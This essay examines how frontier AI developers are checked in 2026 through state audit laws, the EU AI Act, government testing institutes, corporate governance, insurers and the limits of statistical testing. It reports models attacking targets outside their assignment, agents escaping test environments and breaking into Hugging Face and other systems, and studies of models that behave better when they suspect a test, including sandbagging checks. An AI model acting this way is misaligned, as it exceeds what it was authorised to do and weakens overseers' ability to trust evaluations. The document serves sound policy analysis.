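In July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this requirement a significant step beyond the laws in California and New York. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to verification.

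Both of the other states had considered audits. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed an earlier version of SB 53 that would have required them from 2030, to give a young industry time to grow. New York went further and enacted a law that, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported that December, required an annual independent audit. The legislature then repealed that article of the law and replaced it with the one set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed the final version, which has no audit requirement, on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that it brought the law closer to California's.

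The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) gives auditors a legal right of access that METR and Apollo Research don't have. The developer must give its auditor everything "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls.

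The audit may go beyond paperwork, because it covers compliance with a whole section of the Act, including the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Read literally, this would oblige the auditor to ask whether a developer's published safety assessment was honest. An auditor who took that seriously would want much of the evidence that Anthropic gave METR, but another could leave the technical judgements alone and note only that the company had published its framework, followed its procedures and acted in good faith. The Act requires "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI, so how far audits go in practice will depend a great deal on the first few.

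The state itself may learn little. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Both can ask for access to the report, but the Act again allows redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as secrecy permits. The Act gives officials no clear right to an unredacted report, though its drafters evidently thought they might obtain one, since it exempts any unredacted report the state holds from freedom of information requests.

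Employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents get some protection if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. They may report to the agency, the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people within the company, but the list doesn't include the outside auditor. An engineer who wanted to tell the auditor that a safeguard didn't work would have to hope that the company's rules allowed it, or go to the Attorney General instead.

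The penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, the lowest that the Act covers. Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately thorough audit (AAL-2) to cost about the same amount, so a company that refused its first audit might not lose money. Later violations carry fines of up to $3 million each, and a company could commit several at once. Only the Attorney General can sue. For most large developers, the bad publicity would probably matter more than the fine.

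Illinois and New York also forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement is closer to company registration than to a licence. The Illinois statement identifies the developer, its owners and its contacts, and a company that fails to file pays $1,000 a day. Developers renew the New York statement every two years, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The Illinois Act doesn't authorise officials to refuse a filing because a model is dangerous, or to order a developer to withdraw a model after a bad audit.

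### California's auditors without an audit

California has been working on the supply of auditors instead. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law that the governor approved on 9 September 2026. By January 2028, a state agency must write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing any organization that misleads the agency, has a conflict of interest or has cybersecurity lapses. But under the law, no developer has to hire one of these organizations.

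The first version, described in BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025), was closer to Hadfield and Clark's scheme. The Attorney General would have designated private organisations, for renewable three-year terms, to develop safety standards and certify models against them. The final law gives developers only a modest reason to pay for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited under a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

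AB 1405, from the same day, regulates AI auditing more broadly. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California will open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which anyone selling or conducting a covered audit must be registered. The public will be able to report misconduct by auditors. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law.

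In a regulatory market, as Hadfield and Clark describe it, the government requires companies to buy oversight, licenses the sellers, and sets the outcome it wants them to achieve. Illinois requires developers to hire auditors but doesn't license those auditors. California is building a form of licence, though it doesn't require developers to hire anyone, and neither state has set an outcome. The two schemes could still work together. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", and its first audits fall due just as California's criteria should be ready, so a developer unsure whom to hire might well choose an organisation that California had designated.

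Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states' laws amount to a de facto national standard, because developers will operate the same models in those states as everywhere else. The argument is fairly persuasive for published documents. One state's audit could also inform the public everywhere, provided the published version is not too heavily redacted.

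### Attempts to override the states

Congress could replace all of this with a federal law. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal those laws, which stand until a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

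California and Illinois have both prepared for a federal law. California lets developers meet its incident-reporting rules by complying with federal ones, if state officials designate those as equivalent or stricter. Illinois has a similar provision for its whole Act, but only if the federal rules also require equivalent independent audits. Congress would not have to accept these terms. A federal law that overrode the states and required only published frameworks would remove the only American audit requirement before any company had undergone an audit.

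### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act gives a public authority considerably more power than any of the American state laws. Its heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from the providers of general-purpose models. It can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model through an API or to its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the provider to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

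The requirement for routine outside evaluation is in a separate document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act. Its Appendix 3.5, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. Signatories are exempt if, for example, the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they looked early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Companies can also decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but they must then show in some other way that they comply, and they remain subject to the Commission's powers.

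The main gap is internal use. The Act's duties generally depend on a provider placing a model on the European market, so a model that a company uses purely for its own research may be largely exempt. California and Illinois do better, at least on paper. Both require the framework to address catastrophic risks from internal use and require large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of those risks.

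### The government testing institutes

The UK AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. Both employ technical staff who test models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and look for weaknesses in safeguards. Developers give them access under voluntary agreements, sometimes before release. In August 2024, the American body, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI covering major new models.

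These arrangements have already led developers to fix problems, as Brundage and colleagues reported. But neither institute is a regulator, and neither can require a company to submit a model, allow more time for testing, or delay a release. If a developer ended its agreement, the institute could still test the public version, as any customer can.

The British tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show the value and limits of this work. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported on 28 September that the institute had tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In more than a quarter of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software that others would install. It did this several times as often as an earlier OpenAI model. A private customer couldn't have found this, because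 the public version has its filters on. For the same reason, the result doesn't show that customers could use the released model in this way.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, nearly four weeks before the report. The institute may have told OpenAI about the finding earlier, and OpenAI may have acted on it. If OpenAI had ignored the finding, the institute would have had no legal power to hold back the release.

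### Too few auditors

Critics of compulsory audits doubt that anyone is ready to do them. At a hearing on AB 1405 summarised by Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors. She warned that a register without such standards would encourage poor audits and create distrust. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied that businesses couldn't function without audited accounts and that registered auditors could provide similar confidence in AI.

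Legislators in Illinois faced the same objection. In Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, Didech defends the requirement by pointing to small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms. The accounting firms could do part of the job, because they know how to check whether a company followed its own procedures and whether the right person approved a decision. They would be much less useful for judging whether a model that failed a set of biology tests had failed them deliberately. The Act lets them contract with technical experts to fill the gap, but METR, the government institutes and the developers all want to hire the same scarce people.

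The shortage of auditors may be less of a problem than it looks, because only a few companies meet the revenue and computing thresholds. A legal requirement also gives investors and universities a reason to train more auditors, whereas a voluntary scheme that might end next year does not. Still, the Illinois legislature was concerned enough to move the start from 2027 to 2028. An inexperienced team's first audit would probably catch missing documents and broken promises but could easily miss a subtle technical error.

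### Slow laws and unfinished tests

Anthropic gave METR's staff employee-like access within five weeks of Amodei's essay. The audit duty in Illinois will start almost eighteen months after the Act's signing, and California's register may not open until 2029. Frontier developers will probably release several generations of models before either takes effect.

Supporters can answer that the laws avoid much of this problem by regulating procedure. The developer, not any American state, decides which tests to run and what scores are dangerous. It sets these out in its framework, reviews the framework every year, and explains any material change within 30 days. The laws can also adapt to some extent, because New York's new office can make rules and a California department must recommend updates to the legal definitions each year from 2027.

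If the law fixed today's tests, companies could spend years passing them after they had stopped measuring anything important. But because the law is flexible, a company with an undemanding framework can pass its audit, which is the usual weakness of compliance checks. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise", and they want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria rather than confirm the company's. The Illinois Act neither forbids nor requires this.

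Annual audits are also slow for this industry. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the conditions each finding depends on, so that the finding lapses when those conditions change. They also suggest that serious incidents or new releases trigger a fresh review. Under the Illinois Act, a developer could pass its audit in January and make a major change in February, and the auditor might not look again until the following year.

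Legal definitions can miss events that nearly everyone would consider serious. SB 53, which requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Under its definition, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The break-in might instead have qualified as a case of a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, but only if this happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Whether it met those conditions could be argued either way. Illinois shortens the deadline to 72 hours but keeps the same definition.

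### Who supervises the auditors

Auditors and regulators can also come to serve the companies they oversee, which economists call capture. Under the Illinois Act, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The Act prohibits financial interests between them and payment that depends on the result, but an auditor may still hope for next year's contract. The Act also requires the published report to disclose the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest.

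California's rules on moving between auditing a company and working for it became looser as AB 1405 went through the legislature. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for twelve months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous twelve months. According to the official summary, the final law stops auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apparently apply for one as soon as their work on it ends. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods in both directions.

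They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The government would approve its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They would also standardise contract terms so that a company couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. California's procedures for removing a designated organisation would provide part of this. Illinois has nothing comparable, and its Attorney General can penalise a developer for having no audit more easily than for having a bad one.

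Companies can influence the rules as well as the auditors. Rewind 93.5 reports that late amendments to the Illinois bill addressed concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of confidential information. This isn't necessarily regulatory capture, since state Republicans and the emergency management agency had also raised concerns, and an auditor who leaked model weights would do real harm. But it shows that bargaining can shape a legal check, as it shaped the terms of OpenAI's pilots. The legislature, however, bargains once and largely in public, and the result binds companies that took no part.

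### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft certification is the hardest case for supporters of a legal check, because the regulator had nearly everything they ask for. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could inspect Boeing's records, refuse to certify an aircraft, and ground one already in service. But it didn't have enough engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so it authorised a unit of Boeing employees to approve much of the work on its behalf.

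The 737 MAX's flight-control system, MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, but the FAA received information about it in fragments, and officials didn't grasp how much the change mattered. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) blamed Boeing for withholding crucial information and the FAA for grossly insufficient oversight. It also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who did oversight work for the FAA reported undue pressure.

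An Illinois auditor would be better placed than those employees, since the developer can't promote or dismiss an outside firm's staff. The comparison is otherwise worrying, because the FAA failed to notice that a component had changed after the original analysis, despite having decades of experience, agreed engineering standards and many specialists of its own. AI developers change their models and safeguards far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft. The Illinois Act sends the audit report, possibly with redactions, to an emergency management agency and a team of lawyers. Both would find it hard to tell a careful audit from a careless one.

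Delegation itself may not have been the mistake. Commercial flying became extremely safe while the FAA relied on company employees for much of its certification work. Congress kept the practice after the crashes but tightened the FAA's control, requiring the agency to approve the individuals who act for it and setting penalties for managers who interfere with them. That remedy only works if the government has enough experts of its own to supervise the people it relies on. In AI, the British and American institutes have such experts but can't compel developers, while Illinois can compel an audit but has no comparable team to review it. The European Commission has the legal powers and some technical staff, so it is the best placed of them to supervise private evaluators.

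## The case for leaving the check with developers, their boards and the market

Most governments, like Boeing's regulator, have too few experts of their own. They could hire more, or they could leave the check with the developers, who already employ the experts, and rely on boards, courts, customers and insurers to keep the developers careful.

### Why developers might be the best judges

A developer's staff know things about a model that an outsider would need weeks to learn. They chose the training data, watched earlier versions fail, and can often tell a real result from a broken test. Even with help from Anthropic's staff, METR couldn't determine how fast research there was moving. A developer's engineers can also stop a training run as soon as they notice a problem, whereas a regulator would first have to hear about it, understand it, and perhaps defend an order in court.

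Testing methods also change faster than rules. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, based an argument on this when developers' safety frameworks were new and rather vague. He pointed out that nuclear regulators can quantify the risk of damage to a reactor core because they study a specific, limited kind of accident. Nobody could do the same for AI-assisted biological weapons, because there were no cases to study, and he thought mature risk management could easily take decades. So he wanted companies to treat a safety policy like an early product, by publishing a rough version, testing it and fixing what went wrong. He suggested that critics worry less about rigour and more about how often companies revised their policies and whether they resolved the open questions.

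His argument has held up only in part. Anthropic's August risk report is far more thorough than the frameworks he defended. But a company can also revise a policy to promise less, and the number of revisions doesn't show whether they strengthened or weakened it.

Another reason to keep outsiders at a distance is that their access could lead to leaked trade secrets or stolen model weights. Having them work on the developer's premises reduces this risk but does not remove it.

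Supporters add that developers already pay for their failures. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. That maximum is thousands of times the largest fine for a single violation of Illinois' AI law.

### How far its supporters go

President Trump is the most powerful supporter of self-policing. In May he put off signing an order on government vetting of new models because he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. AP's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that on 29 September he promised never to "stifle" the technology and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang have played down fears of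 runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for the safety of its own products.

None of them wants to leave everything to the companies. In June, Trump signed a version of the order that set up a voluntary scheme giving the government up to 30 days to review a model before release. He also said the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation. Zuckerberg has signed an agreement to use an outside auditor. They disagree with supporters of a legal check mostly about whether anyone should be able to compel a developer.

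### The White House accord

The agreement Zuckerberg signed is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes four layers of control. Officials and the companies set dates for these layers at a meeting on 3 December. The White House announced the dates, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported them.

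| Layer | What the company agrees to do | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
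| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls, receive reports from the team and the auditor, and make sure that someone fixes the problems | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify a testing method, so each company can choose its auditor and decide what the audit covers. The auditor reports to the company's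 own board committee. None of the accord's four layers provides for a report to the public or the government, or sets a test result that would require a company to hold back a model.

The accord has the advantage of speed. If the companies keep to the December dates, auditors could start work about a year before Illinois's audit duty begins. The text also says that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time", and a legislature would then have some experience to build on. Securities law might give the accord a little force, because shareholders could sue a listed company that falsely claimed to be complying.

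Competition law could be a serious obstacle. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A legislature can make every developer wait for the same test, but competitors who agree among themselves to wait may look like a cartel, even if they have good reasons.

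### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic and OpenAI have each given a body without a financial stake some authority over the company. Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to have five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They jointly hold a single share of Class T stock. It pays them nothing and they can't sell it, but it gives them the right to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors.

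That majority may be less secure than it sounds. The trust appoints four of seven directors, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), a repost of an NPR report. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* adds that the trust elects only three of them directly and nominates the fourth, who can't join or leave the board without the consent of a nominating committee that the founders will probably control. Anthropic is putting its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. She is a co-founder and the chief executive's sister, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

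Suppose the trustees wanted to stop a release that Dario Amodei supported. They couldn't order him to wait or dismiss him, because their formal power is limited to choosing directors (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). They could advise the board, and if it ignored them, they could replace the directors they control with people who would vote against the release. They might then have three certain votes out of seven and need the nominating committee's help to get a fourth. Customers might already be using the model by then.

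The seven founders could also get rid of the trust if they all agreed and won a majority of the shareholders' votes. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over, for example, whether to spend another two months on tests. Anthropic's employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, so they would have a lot to lose from a long delay, although the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

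OpenAI's history shows this worry is realistic. In November 2023 its board, which had no duty to make money for shareholders, fired Sam Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts how investors and staff with valuable equity campaigned for his return, and he was back within five days. Anthropic's general counsel told anxious clients that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. Nothing public suggests Anthropic's trust has ever tried to remove a director over a safety decision, so nobody knows how such a dispute would go.

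The structure does more to shield Anthropic's leaders from investors. The founders have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and Anthropic has warned investors that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. If the leaders want to hold back a risky model, shareholders will find it hard to stop them. The protection is much weaker if the leaders want to rush a release.

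### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee has more direct power, since it can require safeguards and halt a release. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained twenty concessions in return for letting OpenAI restructure in October 2025. When the company's directors decide safety and security questions, they must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, and the committee oversees those decisions.

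The committee has used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back. This is some of the best evidence that an internal body can make a frontier developer wait, though OpenAI hasn't disclosed when or why the committee intervened.

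Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, doubts that the committee can do its job. The committee's members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that the non-profit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Everyone on the non-profit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had agreed that by late October 2026 it would appoint a second director to serve only on the non-profit's board, but it had not done so by September. It had added two directors to both boards, both of whom run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

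It also isn't known whether anyone told the committee that OpenAI's agents had been escaping their test environments before they attacked Hugging Face. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that it didn't need to be stopped. A committee that depends on staff to report problems can't do much about a warning that staff have dismissed.

OpenAI's committee is an awkward example for anyone who wants to keep government out, because OpenAI promised two state officials that the committee would have its powers. Those officials could presumably object if OpenAI took the powers away. Anthropic's founders could dissolve the company's trust with the help of other shareholders.

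### Lawsuits, customers and investors

The courts can punish a developer without any new AI law, and families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged. These suits work best when the harm has an identifiable victim and the plaintiffs can show what caused it. A catastrophe could cost more than any company owns, and the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to the point of bankruptcy. Liability also comes after the harm, so it can make a developer more careful beforehand only if its executives believe the disaster could happen.

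Customers have a more immediate influence. A business won't want to use agents that break into other companies' systems, and it can quickly switch to a competitor. But customers mainly protect their own interests, and most of the people a biological weapon might kill are not the developer's customers. Some customers want weaker limits. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University wonders whether competition from permissive Chinese models will lead American companies to rethink some of their guardrails.

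Investors may push a developer to be more careful or to release models faster. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, which gives it more to lose from a scandal and more reason to release its next model on time. Legal experts told NPR that concern for the share price could impair judgment on matters such as whether to delay a risky model.

### What insurers could do

An insurer that covers a developer's accidents has its own reason to prevent them. Before selling a policy, it could ask how the developer tests its models, who can access the weights, and what happened in past incidents. It could also send in its own evaluators, charge more for weak safeguards, and refuse to renew the policy if the developer didn't improve. Insurers already do some of this for cybersecurity, for example by asking companies to use multi-factor authentication. California's SB 813 could help a little,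 because a developer that can show a court that it was audited might be cheaper to insure.

An insurer could see a good deal but report very little, since its findings would normally stay confidential. It could stop a model only if the developer couldn't operate without insurance. At present the richest developers can go without it and pay for any damage themselves.

Insurers would also struggle to price the risk, because they have no past catastrophes from frontier AI to work from. A single flaw could affect thousands of companies that use the same model, and all of them could claim at once. An insurer would cap its payouts to protect itself, and would have no financial reason to worry about damage above the cap. The worst disasters, which matter most here, would far exceed it. To judge even the smaller risks, insurers would need people with the same skills as METR's staff, and such people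 are already scarce.

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators must buy private insurance up to a fixed amount. All operators contribute to a fund that covers damage beyond that amount, and the law limits their total liability. Insurers could then cover reactors without risking bankruptcy. A similar scheme for AI might work, but Congress would have to create it, so it would hardly count as leaving the check to the market.

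### Pauses and dropped pledges

Developers held back models in 2026 when no law required it. The clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Self-policing should work this way, with a company finding a fault in its own tests and giving up a product before customers can use it.

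The other pauses are weaker evidence. In August, OpenAI halted some training and evaluation after the Hugging Face attack and an early finding that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after break-ins by its own models. The companies lost valuable time, so the pauses were more than symbolic. But each followed an incident that the safeguards had failed to prevent, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

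Over the same year, developers loosened their promises to stop in advance. In February, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy the pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for this change is that a careful developer that stops alone may only let a careless one overtake it. But every developer in a close race can use the same argument to continue, which makes self-policing less reliable.

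The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, but only one begun jointly by well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, under verifiable terms. Neither has defined what would trigger or end such a pause, or who would decide.

OpenAI's policies show another difficulty. Its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, calls for a review at least once a year and an update before any model reaches a critical level of capability. OpenAI had announced an update by the time it declared Astra critical for cyber risk, but Not For Private Gain found that it still hadn't added the safeguards such a model would need. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower document to comply with California and EU law. The Preparedness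 Framework provides for outside evaluations, while the newer document says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". OpenAI can be fined in California for violating the newer document. Supporters of self-policing could fairly point out that companies promise less when their promises are enforceable, though this also suggests that OpenAI wanted room to break its more generous promises.

### The AI Safety Index

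For the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, while xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling extremely capable AI.

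The grades call for some caution because the institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, and another concerns how the company engages with safety regulation. A developer could therefore lose marks for opposing new laws, so the overall grade is a poor test of whether self-policing works. The evidence also predates the summer's incidents and the pauses that followed.

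Mistral's last place gives only limited support to the case against regulation, even though Mistral is the leading developer in Europe, which has the strictest law. The European Commission couldn't enforce the law's rules for general-purpose models until August, and those rules also cover the American companies at the top of the table.

The reviewers' specific findings are more useful than the grades. At xAI they found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking dangerous test results to decisions about releasing a model. Elon Musk signed the White House accord for xAI. The accord lets xAI choose its own auditor, whose report will go to a committee of xAI's board.

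## The case that present tests cannot show a model to be safe

Even if xAI hired an excellent auditor and showed it everything, the auditor would still have to judge from tests and records whether a model was safe, and some researchers think nobody can yet do this reliably. They think a better contract, law or board would help only up to a point until the science improves.

They draw different conclusions from this. Some mainly want better measurement. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, thinks researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems well. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to know whether a result holds outside the settings in which the model was tested. Others would put the burden of proof on the developer, so that doubt about a model counts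 against releasing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go furthest, arguing in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody could make a superhuman AI safe with anything like present methods, and that governments should halt its development.

### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose a model does something disastrous in a fraction *p* of its tasks. If testers run *n* independent trials, the chance that none of them goes wrong is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 trials, the chance of seeing a failure is about 9.5%, so the testers would probably see nothing wrong. If customers then gave the model a million tasks, it would do something disastrous in about 100 of them.

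Testers have the reverse problem of estimating the failure rate *p* from the results. After *n* trials without a failure, they can calculate the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is roughly −3. They can then say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than this.

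| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Failures this rate would bring in a million tasks | Chance that this many trials would reveal a 1-in-10,000 failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 | Almost certain |

A developer can run 30,000 trials quite cheaply if each is a short question. Running that many is much harder when each trial takes an agent hours and somebody has to check what the agent did. Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is far too high if a single failure could kill thousands of people.

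Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after its models broke into outside systems, and it disclosed three incidents in July. If each incident came from a single run in that set, the rate was about 1 in 47,000, and a tester who repeated 1,000 such runs would have had about a 2% chance of seeing a break-in.

We usually learn less from real tests than the formula suggests. The formula requires independent trials, but a thousand rewordings of one scenario may be worth little more than a few trials. Somebody also has to recognise each failure, and the tasks have to resemble real use. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) pointed out that a catastrophe might come from several models together, or from one model that contributed indirectly through a long chain of causes. Testing each model alone could miss both. Reuel similarly notes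 that each step from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation to the result.

### When the model recognises the test

The bound of 3/*n* also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Suppose it recognises half of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, regardless of how it would behave in real use. A thousand clean trials then count as only 500, and the highest plausible failure rate doubles to 0.6%. If it recognises 99% of them, only ten trials count and the rate could be as high as 26%. If it recognises them all, testers learn nothing about its behaviour in real use, even from a million clean trials. Testers rarely know what share of their tests a model recognises.

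Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that models behave better when they believe they are being tested. They taught two OpenAI models to reason about rules against covert action, such as hiding information from the user, and then tested them in a wide range of staged situations. In one of the models, o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models also mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and in an experimental training run at OpenAI such mentions became more common as training continued. When the researchers altered this reasoning, models that believed they were in a test behaved better and models that didn't behaved worse, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the test.

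OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging. Apollo gave the model reason to think that a high score might lead its developer to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. GPT-5.5 still answered almost every question correctly. However, in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control versions. GPT-5.5 may have no tendency to sandbag, or it may have answered honestly because it suspected that someone was checking.

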